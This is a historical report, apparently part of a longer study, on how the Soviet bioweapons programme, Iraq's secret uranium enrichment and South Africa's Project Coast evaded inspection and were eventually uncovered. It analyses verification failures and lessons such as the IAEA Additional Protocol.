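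Reviews of Soviet scientific literature had a similar weakness. Most governments publish some of their defensive research, but Zilinskas found that Soviet journals described no work as biological defence. The anti-plague scientists published some of their results as ordinary research. The absence of openly defensive papers looks suspicious in hindsight, but an analyst at the time could easily have attributed it to general Soviet secrecy. In 1984 William Kucewicz of the *Wall Street Journal* used published research and interviews with émigré scientists to argue that Soviet institutes were applying genetic engineering to weapons. He was right about the programme, though he had no documents or direct evidence to prove it.

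The same year, the US government formally accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive biological programme and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxins in war. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that both charges appeared in the government's first report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations. Washington believed that a yellow substance falling on villages in South-East Asia contained fungal poisons from the Soviet Union. Several American scientists argued that this "yellow rain" was bee droppings, and the University of Maryland slides state that the Soviet programme did not make such poisons. The government was right about the weapons programme but probably wrong about the toxins, and people who doubted the toxin charge had a reason to distrust the other.

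### The Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths

In April 1979 people in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The source was Compound 19, a military institute that belonged to the Ministry of Defence and not to Biopreparat. According to Smithson, spores escaped because staff had not replaced a ventilation filter.

In March 1980, the US Defense Intelligence Agency made the case for an accident, using four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims. The patients' symptoms did not match anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin. Seven or eight military reservists who had been inside the complex died of pulmonary anthrax, which is caught by inhaling the spores. About ten days after the accident, a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was to blame.

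The authorities then moved the anthrax patients to a military hospital and ordered residents to get vaccinated. Health officials might have done the same if meat had caused the outbreak, as the official story claimed. But workers also bulldozed large parts of the military complex or covered them with new asphalt, which was much harder to reconcile with that story.

Moscow kept to that story for 13 years. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry accused them of harming the Convention and détente, the easing of Cold War tensions. From 1986 to 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, the country's former chief sanitary physician, presented the meat explanation at Convention meetings in Geneva and to audiences in the United States.

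Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the US government to give up biological weapons, was the best known of the Western scientists who found the account plausible. He heard it from Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and helped to arrange their American tour in 1988. Anthrax occurs in livestock in the Urals, and people do catch it from infected meat. The doctors also described intestinal damage in the victims. Anthrax spreading through the blood had caused this damage, so it did not show how the victims had caught the disease. Meselson had also criticised the yellow rain charge and had good reason to treat American allegations with caution. He had long wanted to investigate in Sverdlovsk, but could not until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

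Meselson, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin and their colleagues visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team began with a list of 68 victims that officials had compiled to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, surviving medical notes and interviews with relatives and survivors. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies. These showed heavy bleeding around the chest lymph nodes, which is characteristic of inhaled anthrax.

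The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and worked out where most of them had been during the day in early April 1979. Most of these places fell within a narrow strip that ran from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge, about four kilometres away. Farther along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant about 50 kilometres from the compound. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along this line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first patients fell ill.

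After Meselson and his colleagues published these findings in *Science* in November 1994, the meat story was no longer tenable. The cases lay in a line downwind of a military laboratory, whereas contaminated meat would have caused cases wherever people bought and ate it.

Estimates of the amount released still differ widely. Meselson's team calculated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores had escaped, while Smithson puts the figure at about 100 grams. The study proved that anthrax had escaped from a military site and that the Soviet government had lied about it. But a laboratory might hold a gram of spores for permitted vaccine tests, so the study could not prove what the site was for. Evidence of the site's purpose came from people inside the programme.

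### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. In October 1989, while on a trip to France to buy laboratory equipment, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence flew him to England within hours and debriefed him over several years. Most other people didn't learn his name until a British newspaper published his story in 1994.

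Biopreparat's cover had made his escape easier, because a civilian research organisation had ordinary reasons to buy foreign equipment and its directors could travel abroad on ordinary business. No comparable witness has come from the military institutes. In 2006 Zilinskas wrote that nobody from the Ministry of Defence had yet spoken truthfully about its part of the programme, which he considered the larger and more important part.

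On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain privately confronted Moscow with Pasechnik's information. They wanted to settle the matter without a public dispute, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader. Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw Soviet arms production wrote the reply, and Alibek delivered it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

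That same month Lev Zaikov, the Party secretary responsible for the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page account of the programme. The account was partly candid, but it contained disinformation and claimed that the Americans had such a programme too. Gorbachev then told Western leaders that he did not know of any biological weapons, and later that the Soviet Union had none.

It is unclear how far Gorbachev had tried to stop the programme before then. Smithson says that in the winter of 1987 he approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan to develop new agents and build new production plants. Zilinskas writes that in the same year he approved a secret decree that gradually reduced the programme. Party papers described in the University of Maryland slides may explain part of the contradiction. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment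 for filling weapons, while advanced research continued. The military and Biopreparat were to finish the destruction within 18 months but obtained repeated extensions, some into 1990.

The Politburo took up the question because negotiators were close to agreeing on foreign visits to chemical sites, and the visitors might come across biological weapons. The prospect of inspection led the government to destroy the most incriminating evidence years before anyone inspected a Biopreparat plant, but the offensive research went on.

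### The visits and Yeltsin's admission

In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Alibek helped prepare the visits and later wrote that the Soviet aim was to conceal the programme. The hosts took up much of the visitors' time with speeches and long meals and presented the institutes as civilian and defensive.

The experts still found much that did not fit the Soviet account. The institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, had a chamber for testing airborne bacteria that seemed far too large for its declared work. At Vector, a junior scientist told the British microbiologist David Kelly that the institute was working on smallpox virus, which international rules allowed the Soviet Union to keep only at a laboratory in Moscow. Senior staff quickly contradicted their colleague. Thanks to Pasechnik, the experts knew what to look for, but the Soviet side had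 an explanation for everything they saw. The experts left convinced that the programme was offensive, but without physical proof that would satisfy a sceptic.

Alibek was among the Soviet experts who visited American sites in December 1991. He had believed the official Soviet claim that the United States still had an offensive programme, but after seeing disused buildings and laboratories converted to other work, he concluded that it had none. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992. As second in command of the whole organisation, he had known far more about it than Pasechnik did.

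By then Russia had admitted the programme. Early in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told the British and American governments privately that the Soviet Union had lied to them, and on 11 April he issued a decree that ended offensive work. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin acted partly under American pressure and had a political reason to distance himself from the Soviet leaders, but his admission matched what Pasechnik had said and the visitors had seen.

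The detection lag was 19 years, counting from the 1973 decree on Biopreparat to Yeltsin's decree of April 1992. Outsiders had voiced specific suspicions for nearly 17 of those years, since the *Boston Globe* report. A satellite, a medical informant and a review of journals could each provide grounds for suspicion, but confirmation required defectors and a change of government. Iraq, by contrast, had to admit inspectors after losing a war in 1991.

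### The failure to open the military sites

Yeltsin's officials soon proved less forthcoming than the admission had suggested. In 1992 Russia filed an account of the Soviet programme for the Convention's yearly exchange of information, but Western governments considered it seriously incomplete. Another scientist from Pasechnik's former institute defected. The United States and Britain pressed for talks, which took place in Moscow that September.

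In the resulting trilateral statement, Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention and that some offensive work had continued until March 1992. It also promised access to its military sites. American and British teams visited several more non-military facilities between 1992 and 1994, and the visits confirmed their view of the old programme.

American and British inspectors never got into the main military institutes at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg. The trilateral process allowed reciprocal visits, and Russian negotiators used this effectively. They said the three governments must first agree on detailed rules and definitions, because the lack of them had led to false accusations. They also asked to inspect American military medical laboratories overseas. The demand for clear rules was reasonable, but the arguments about them went on until 1996, and Russia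 opened no military sites.

Russian teams meanwhile visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Their intrusive questions gave the pharmaceutical industry another reason to oppose the inspection protocol proposed for the Convention.

Historians disagree about how much of the failure was Yeltsin's fault. He complained that his own deputies obstructed him, and for several years American officials said publicly that he wanted to comply. But he had put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons programme, in charge of the commission that was supposed to end the biological one. He promised to dismiss Kuntsevich and others who had run the old programmes, but according to the University of Maryland slides, he never did. By 1996 he no longer wanted President Clinton to raise the subject.

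The confirmation in 1992 covered mainly Biopreparat, the civilian part of the programme. Western officials had visited many of its buildings, and two of its senior managers had defected. Outsiders have not been able to check whether the military part ended.

### Current allegations against Russia

The US government has gradually hardened its view that the programme did not end. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, notes that in April 2021 the State Department's annual compliance report stated explicitly for the first time that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme and was violating the Convention. It adds that Washington did not raise the charge through the Convention's own procedures.

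The US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025), which covers 2024, repeats the finding and accuses Russia of violating Articles I and II. The department believes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, and four companies that it said supported them.

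The published evidence is mostly about secrecy and construction. Russia has never disclosed its military biological sites in its yearly declarations under the Convention, and it has made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme. It is spending millions of dollars to renovate the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists developed viruses as weapons. These facts are consistent with an offensive programme, but a state may also modernise an old laboratory for biodefence. Much of the intelligence behind the American judgement is presumably secret.

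Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in 2012. They thought Russia might have kept parts of an offensive programme, but that the situation might also be better than people feared, because nobody outside knew what had happened in the three military institutes since 1992. The State Department may have learned more since then, but it has published nothing that would let an outsider resolve the question.

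Russia rejects the accusation. In 2021 its foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed that year's American report as "information noise" without conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russian officials had by then gone back on Yeltsin's admission. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia's official position in 2012 was that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme. That denial of the Soviet programme contradicts Russia's signed statement of 1992, the accounts of several former insiders and what foreign visitors saw at the plants.

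Moscow also accuses the United States of running biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes Russia's claims about Western "biolabs" as a long-standing disinformation campaign. In a 2025 statement at the United Nations, Russia repeated this accusation and called for a legally binding protocol with effective verification, while keeping its own military institutes closed to outsiders.

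The dispute continued in 2026, when Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that neither Washington nor Kyiv had answered Russia's questions, according to Kommersant's *Russia Received No Answers from the US and Ukraine on Biolabs* (2026). Kommersant also reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, had published material in June describing about 40 American biological laboratories in Ukraine that studied pathogens. Studying pathogens is lawful, so even an accurate count of the laboratories would not establish a violation. In March 2022 the United Nations said it had no information about any violation by Ukraine or the United States, and in November 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to investigate.

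## Iraq's secret uranium enrichment beside an inspected research centre

In the 1980s international inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre twice a year and found its declared material in order. From 1982 Iraq also ran a secret nuclear programme, much of it in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors could go only to agreed places, unlike the Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919.

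Most of the secret work was on enrichment, which raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. A state may lawfully enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if it declares the material.

### What the inspectors checked at Tuwaitha

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a check called a material balance, IAEA inspectors measure the declared uranium and plutonium at agreed points and compare the results with the operator's records. If somebody has taken declared fuel for a weapon, the figures should no longer match.

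At Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, the inspectors checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, says in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American government laboratory PNNL, that Iraqi escorts had taken inspectors to only two or three facilities before the war. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, which Iraq had built against air attack, hid a research area that no inspector had entered until Perricos's team found it. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that Iraq did most of its secret development work there.

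The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, says in its *Testimony* that the IAEA consistently called Iraq's compliance "exemplary" before the war. That description was accurate for the buildings the agency inspected.

A material balance can reveal only the loss of recorded material. In July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. It had imported some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and had extracted the rest at home as a by-product of phosphate fertiliser. Iraq could use this uranium in uninspected buildings to work towards a bomb without touching its declared fuel, which appeared intact when inspectors checked it in May 1991.

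Iraq also cheated on a small scale in the inspected part of Tuwaitha. It secretly made about three grams of plutonium using a Soviet-built reactor that was under safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks. This was far too little for a weapon, but the routine inspections missed it.

According to Jay Davis and David Kay in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA had the authority to demand a special inspection of other places but had never done so anywhere. Kay led three of the 1991 inspection teams, and Davis served on two. They found no record of any treaty member asking for a special inspection in Iraq or offering information to justify one. The agency's directors would probably have refused such information, because they had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

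Garry Dillon and Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team one after the other, attribute the failure to "a fundamental weakness of the system itself". In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, they argue that the agency's staff had applied the system as governments designed it. This is fair to the inspectors but less convincing as a defence of the agency's leaders and member governments, who had a legal way to look further and never tried it.

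### Petrochemical-3

In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that their government had decided to enrich uranium secretly because of the attack. Davis and Kay note that Iraq's intentions for Osirak remain unknown. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a physicist who had studied in Manchester and London, appears to have led the new programme. He said the government preferred enrichment partly because it would give the country dual-use factories and trained staff.

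In 1982 Iraqi scientists began exploring several enrichment methods. They put most of their money into electromagnetic separation, a slow and costly method that the United States had used for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned. They later invested more in centrifuges, which most countries now prefer.

The programme's cover name was Petrochemical-3, or PC-3. Dillon and Baute describe four groups: one for gaseous diffusion and later centrifuges, one for electromagnetic separation and uranium processing, one for engineering, administration and purchasing, and one for the weapon. The groups worked at many sites, several of which had a lawful purpose.

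| Site | Lawful or claimed purpose | Secret work |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Nuclear research | Most development work on enrichment, except centrifuges |
| Tarmiya | Making electrical transformers | First large enrichment plant |
| Al Qaim | Phosphate fertiliser | Extracting uranium |
| Rashdiya | Former water research establishment | Centrifuge development |
| Al Qa Qaa | Conventional explosives | Explosive parts for a nuclear weapon |
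| Al Atheer | Materials science | Weapon development |

Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, lacked the multiple fences and air defences that would have marked it as important, but the whole district around it was a military exclusion zone. A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings to Iraqi specifications. Iraq then reused the plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, farther north.

The weapons programme drew its leaders and much of its workforce from the lawful research centre, and trained them there. Jaffar was vice-chairman of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, which ran Tuwaitha. PC-3 belonged to the commission until 1989, when it moved to the state corporation for military industry. PC-3's engineers built and tested several generations of equipment at Tuwaitha, and gained the experience they needed for the large plants.

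Tuwaitha's civilian research also provided an innocent explanation for what visitors might see there. When Perricos's team found huge magnets in the physics building, their hosts said they were for experiments unrelated to separating uranium. A physics laboratory might well own large magnets, so the inspectors could not reject the explanation on the spot.

Much of the purchasing also looked ordinary. Any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools and electronics for electromagnetic separation without special permission. Iraq's State Electric Establishment, a civilian body, ordered large iron parts from a European foundry. Davis and Kay leave open whether the large quantities should have alerted intelligence services. The centrifuge programme needed export-controlled goods, which Iraq also obtained from Western suppliers, often through intermediaries. According to an inspection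 report that Davis and Kay quote, some manufacturers may not have known who the final customer was, but the intermediaries "certainly" did.

Estimates of the programme's size vary. In 1992 Davis and Kay put its value at perhaps $5–10 billion and its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Dillon and Baute, writing in 2001 with far more Iraqi documents, say only that it cost more than $3 billion.

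### How the programme came to light

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq held Western hostages, some of them near nuclear sites. It released them in December, and American analysts examined particles the hostages had carried away. According to one American official, the particles showed signs of electromagnetic enrichment. Such traces can show what kind of work was done near a person, but not its scale or purpose. American officials did not consider the evidence conclusive.

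During the air war, American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. An aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. The Americans concluded that the building mattered and destroyed the site without knowing what it was for.

Security Council resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and open any site to inspectors. Iraq first denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. On 27 April it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the uranium plant at Al Qaim, but omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer, according to an IAEA text republished by the Federation of American Scientists.

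The first inspectors arrived in May and found stripped buildings and burned records. At Tarmiya, the electricity supply was far too large for a transformer factory, so the cover story was almost certainly false. But the supply alone didn't show what the site was for, because many industries use a lot of power. Back at the IAEA's offices, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, recognised the layout of an electromagnetic enrichment plant in the team's photographs.

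While the first team was still in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic project. His testimony explained the buildings at Tarmiya. Newspapers reported that he said Iraq had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but American officials said he had no first-hand knowledge of the amount.

Overhead photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and driving them away. Inspectors used the photographs to decide where to go, though nobody could be sure from them what the discs were. On 23 June a team asked to enter an army base at Abu Ghraib, where it could see crates through the fence. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the base was empty.

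On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another military compound, near Fallujah. Guards again refused to let them in, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred lorries leaving by the back. Others drove after the convoy and photographed enrichment equipment on the lorries, even though Iraqi security men fired shots. When asked to bring the convoy back, Iraq assembled a different one.

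The photographs proved that Iraq had a large undeclared programme and was hiding it. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work but said it was peaceful. Dust from the buildings and equipment independently confirmed the enrichment. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), analysts found uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared before 7 July, and some of it could have come only from electromagnetic separation. The dust could not show whether Iraq wanted the uranium for a reactor or a bomb.

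Documents found in September settled the question of the programme's purpose. A team led by Kay searched two buildings in central Baghdad. A defector had told American intelligence which building and room to search, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). In the first building, on 23 September, the inspectors found technical reports on weapon design. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them early the next morning with some missing, but the inspectors had hidden other papers in their clothes.

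The second building, the headquarters of PC-3, was across the street from hotels the inspectors had used for months. When the inspectors tried to leave with PC-3's personnel and purchasing records, Iraqi security forces held them in the car park for four days while television crews broadcast the siege. The inspectors read some documents to their own headquarters by telephone. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna.

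The papers from the first building included a progress report for the first half of 1990, which identified Al Atheer as the centre for developing and producing nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials replied that Al Atheer was only studying what a weapon would require if the leadership ever decided to build one. Thorne dates their admission about the site to October 1991, but Baute says they denied its purpose until 1995.

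Even with unlimited access, inspectors did not uncover everything quickly. Until August 1995, Iraq maintained that its centrifuge work had been at Tuwaitha. That month General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised all the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. According to an IAEA report on the disclosures, Iraqi officials then conceded that the work had been at Rashdiya, as the agency had long believed.

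The programme started in 1982 and was confirmed in the summer of 1991, a detection lag of nine years. The year of first suspicion is less certain. Thorne mentions that the press had speculated for some years before the war without hard information. Dillon and Baute think published reports from the later 1980s should have aroused suspicion. The air raids of January 1991 stopped the main work, although Iraq continued to hide equipment and records.

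### How close Iraq was to a weapon

Before the war, American analysts thought Iraq might make a single crude device in less than a year through a crash programme, but would need five to ten years for serial production. Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges and dismissed electromagnetic separation as too inefficient. Davis and Kay call that dismissal a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent specialists. Anthony Fainberg's *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards* (1993) describes the Iraqi effort as suspected but "grossly underestimated".

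Some estimates made after the war were far too high. In the summer of 1991 American officials leaked an estimate that Iraq had made about 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The inspectors thought it had made three kilograms at most. Iraq declared about 600 grams of uranium from Tarmiya, enriched on average to only 4 per cent. It had enriched less than about a gram to more than 10 per cent.

Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Ahmed Hashim, a consultant whom the *New York Times* interviewed, thought Iraq might have exploded one by 1993 or 1994. Both estimates assume that Tarmiya would have worked. When the war began, 8 of its 70 planned separation units were running, and none had reached its intended performance. Davis and Kay estimated that the plant could have supplied one or two bombs a year at full output. Dillon and Baute's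 estimate was lower, at enough for one a year from Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat combined.

Iraq would also have needed a working bomb design. A later IAEA report, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, found that Iraq had made major progress on the design but still faced "significant hurdles" before it could produce a first device.

Iraq also had a faster route to a bomb, using fuel it had already declared. It held about 45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, from France and the Soviet Union, for its research reactors. Iraq planned to divert this fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990 and turn it into metal for a weapon by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The next material balance would have exposed the theft, but inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq would have had several months' start. Work was already behind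 schedule when the bombing stopped it in January. American analysts had misjudged Iraq's factories, but their warning about a crash programme was close to what Iraq was attempting.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's existing inspection agreement. It allows the agency to look for undeclared work as well as check declared material. Besides declaring its uranium and plutonium, a state that accepts the Protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its fuel-related research even where no nuclear material is present, and its production and export of certain specialised equipment.

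Inspectors can then visit any building on a declared nuclear site, at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. If the state cannot let them in, it has to offer access to a nearby place or another way to answer their question.

The samples are usually dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces with a cloth. Analysts can measure the enrichment of single particles, so traces may reveal work that a state has stopped or moved. The agency began using this technique in 1996 under its existing agreements, and the Protocol lets it sample more widely.

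Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, argues that with such powers the inspectors would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, because the Protocol would have required Iraq to describe those buildings and open them. The argument is weaker for Tarmiya and Rashdiya, which were separate sites that somebody would first have had to suspect. Baute acknowledges this when he says that inspectors also need published reports and information from other governments.

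The agency still depends on governments for many of its leads. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency receives voluntary tips from national intelligence services, adds its own limited information and then investigates the suspect site. Governments may withhold what they know to protect their sources. Inspectors also have much narrower rights under the Protocol than they had in Iraq after 1991. Dillon and Baute describe those earlier rights as far beyond what any state would grant voluntarily.

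The Protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state with something to hide can decline to join, or can stop cooperating, as Iran did in 2021. In 2001 Dillon and Baute complained of a "poor and slow response" from governments. Inspectors also have difficulty detecting weapon assembly, the last stage of a programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, whereas making the nuclear material usually takes large plants or leaves traces.

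Baker finds no known major failure where the Protocol is in force, while the older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. But this comparison rests on only a few known attempts to cheat and cannot include any that remain secret.

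## South Africa's Project Coast and its front companies

South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Six years later its army set up a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, and put Wouter Basson, a military doctor of about 30, in charge. The army hid the work in companies it founded to look private, whereas Iraq hid much of its nuclear work inside a state research centre.

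The main history of the programme is *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb had investigated the programme for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined the crimes of apartheid. They drew on captured documents, interviews with the scientists and daily reports from Basson's criminal trial. The trial judge rejected some of the testimony they describe.

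### Why the army wanted the programme

In the 1970s P. W. Botha, first as defence minister and then as prime minister, told white South Africans that they faced a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow. Until 1973 a civilian official, the Defence Secretary, had to approve everything the armed forces bought, but his government removed that check. Gould and Folb think a project like Coast would have been difficult to launch while the post existed.

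The official reason for Project Coast was that the army feared a chemical attack in Angola, where South African troops were fighting. Gould and Folb found no reliable evidence that those troops or their Angolan allies, UNITA, ever faced one. The army only began to work out how soldiers should protect themselves in 1986, five years after the project started, so this fear was probably not the main motive.

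Opposition at home was probably more important. In June 1976 police shot schoolchildren protesting in Soweto, a black township near Johannesburg, and the killings damaged South Africa's reputation abroad. General Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, later said the army wanted a way to control crowds without live ammunition. This does not fully explain the programme either, because the police already had tear gas in 1976 and chose to shoot.

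### How the front companies worked

The defence minister, General Magnus Malan, approved three front companies. Delta G Scientific, founded in 1982, did the chemical work. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, on a large property north of Pretoria, did the biological work and tested Delta G's products on animals. Infladel handled money and security. The army paid it from a secret defence fund, and it passed the money to the two laboratories.

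Roodeplaat's directors held equal shares in the company, but they owned it in name only because each had to sign a blank, undated form transferring his shares.

Roodeplaat presented itself as a contract laboratory for medicine, farming and veterinary science. It tested antibiotics for drug companies, and its scientists published some of their results. Schalk van Rensburg, one of the directors, said that commercial work grew from 5 per cent of projects to about 30 per cent but never took more than a tenth of the budget. Roodeplaat's services were hard to sell because it did not follow Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for test data, until shortly before the company was sold in 1991. Anyone who examined the business closely would have wondered how it paid for its laboratories. Delta G also took on some commercial projects, including a herbicide for sugar cane.

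Both companies recruited through universities. Delta G's first managing director, Willie Basson, headed the chemistry department at the University of Pretoria, and the rector let him ask colleagues to help plan a defensive chemical programme. Daan Goosen, a veterinarian who ran an animal research centre at a Pretoria hospital, started Roodeplaat and hired people he knew and trusted. The companies paid better than the army, and their staff could keep in touch with scientists abroad. By 1987 Delta G employed 165 people, about 20 of them scientists.

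The army increased its control over both companies in 1986. Philip Mijburgh, Malan's nephew and a former member of the medical unit that Wouter Basson commanded, took over Delta G. Wynand Swanepoel, a Special Forces dentist close to Basson, replaced Goosen at Roodeplaat.

As at Biopreparat, many employees knew only their own task. Delta G's workers stripped the labels from incoming raw materials. The production manager received instructions without product names, though he could often guess them. Lucia Steenkamp, a chemist who did her doctoral research on AIDS at Delta G, thought Basson was a customer from Armscor, the state arms company. She reported to him every four months without knowing that he was an officer or that the army had created Delta G.

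### Tear gas, drugs and poisons

Delta G's main military product was CR, a tear gas much stronger than the older CS. The company made at least 20 tonnes. The police and army used it on crowds without revealing that they had changed gases, even when a health worker asked. Delta G also made about a tonne of methaqualone, a sedative sold on the street as Mandrax, and nearly a tonne of MDMA (ecstasy). Gould and Folb say that weapons research cannot explain such quantities and that the purpose remains unknown. The trial judge accepted that the programme had built prototype weapons containing methaqualone.

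Roodeplaat worked on a smaller scale, and Gould and Folb found no evidence that it stockpiled agents. Its scientists looked for poisons that a pathologist would not detect after death. In 1989 the head of research drew up a list of prepared biological agents and gave it to members of the police and army.

Gould and Folb conclude that the programme's products were mainly for controlling crowds and killing individuals. The army's Special Forces ran secret units that murdered opponents of apartheid and some of the army's own members. Men from these units testified that they had obtained poisoned beer to kill two members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. Roodeplaat scientists testified that the company had prepared poisoned beer. The judge found no proof that the beer had killed the two men or that Basson knew about it.

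Roodeplaat also tried to develop a vaccine against pregnancy. Goosen told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the plan was to give it to black women without their knowledge. Van Rensburg said Basson had described it to him as a contraceptive for women soldiers in UNITA. The scientists never produced a working vaccine.

At Basson's trial, his lawyer argued that the chemists had made poisons to develop defences against them and protect important people. Protective work is lawful under the Convention, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the interest in untraceable poisons, since a bodyguard or doctor needs to recognise poisoning. Goosen testified that 177 of the 203 project files recovered after Basson's arrest concerned biological weapons, and only 34 of those were about antidotes or treatment. Klaus Psotta, a chemist who had worked for both companies, said he could hardly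 imagine any purpose for some of his work except killing enemies of the state. Under cross-examination, he admitted that nobody had specifically asked him to prepare a poison for use.

### The sale of the companies and the first investigations

The companies passed into private ownership while they were still working for the army. Medchem, whose directors included Mijburgh, acquired Delta G in 1989, and Delta G officially became private in 1990. Roodeplaat was privatised in 1991. Hennie Bruwer, a forensic auditor, calculated that privatising Delta G cost the state 37 million rand. Mijburgh made a profit of about 15 million rand. The sales attracted investigative journalists, who reported on them and on the programme.

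In March 1991, Botha's successor, President F. W. de Klerk, ordered Project Coast not to make lethal chemical agents. In 1992 he asked General Pierre Steyn to investigate whether secret forces were behind the country's political violence. Burglars broke into Steyn's house and stole his computer, and a car was permanently parked outside. When Steyn complained about the surveillance, General Kat Liebenberg, the head of the armed forces and one of Basson's protectors, said he could watch anyone he wanted.

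That same year, the Office for Serious Economic Offences, the state's fraud investigator, began to look into Project Coast. It asked General Daniel Knobel, the army's surgeon-general, to explain how the programme's companies were connected. Knobel was formally responsible for the programme, but he had to get many of the answers from Basson.

South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. According to Gould and Folb, documents show that officials intended to hide the production and stockpiling of CR. Gould and Folb also report an allegation that the army dumped the programme's drugs and chemicals in the sea nine days after the signing. They date Delta G's last delivery of MDMA to Basson to the following month.

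The American and British governments intervened late, in April 1994, when their ambassadors protested privately to de Klerk shortly before the country's first democratic election. The two governments wanted to be sure that the programme had ended and that its expertise would not spread, and Basson's trips to Libya worried them. It is unclear how much their intelligence services had known in the 1980s, or when they first suspected a weapons programme. Neither government used the Convention's complaint procedures.

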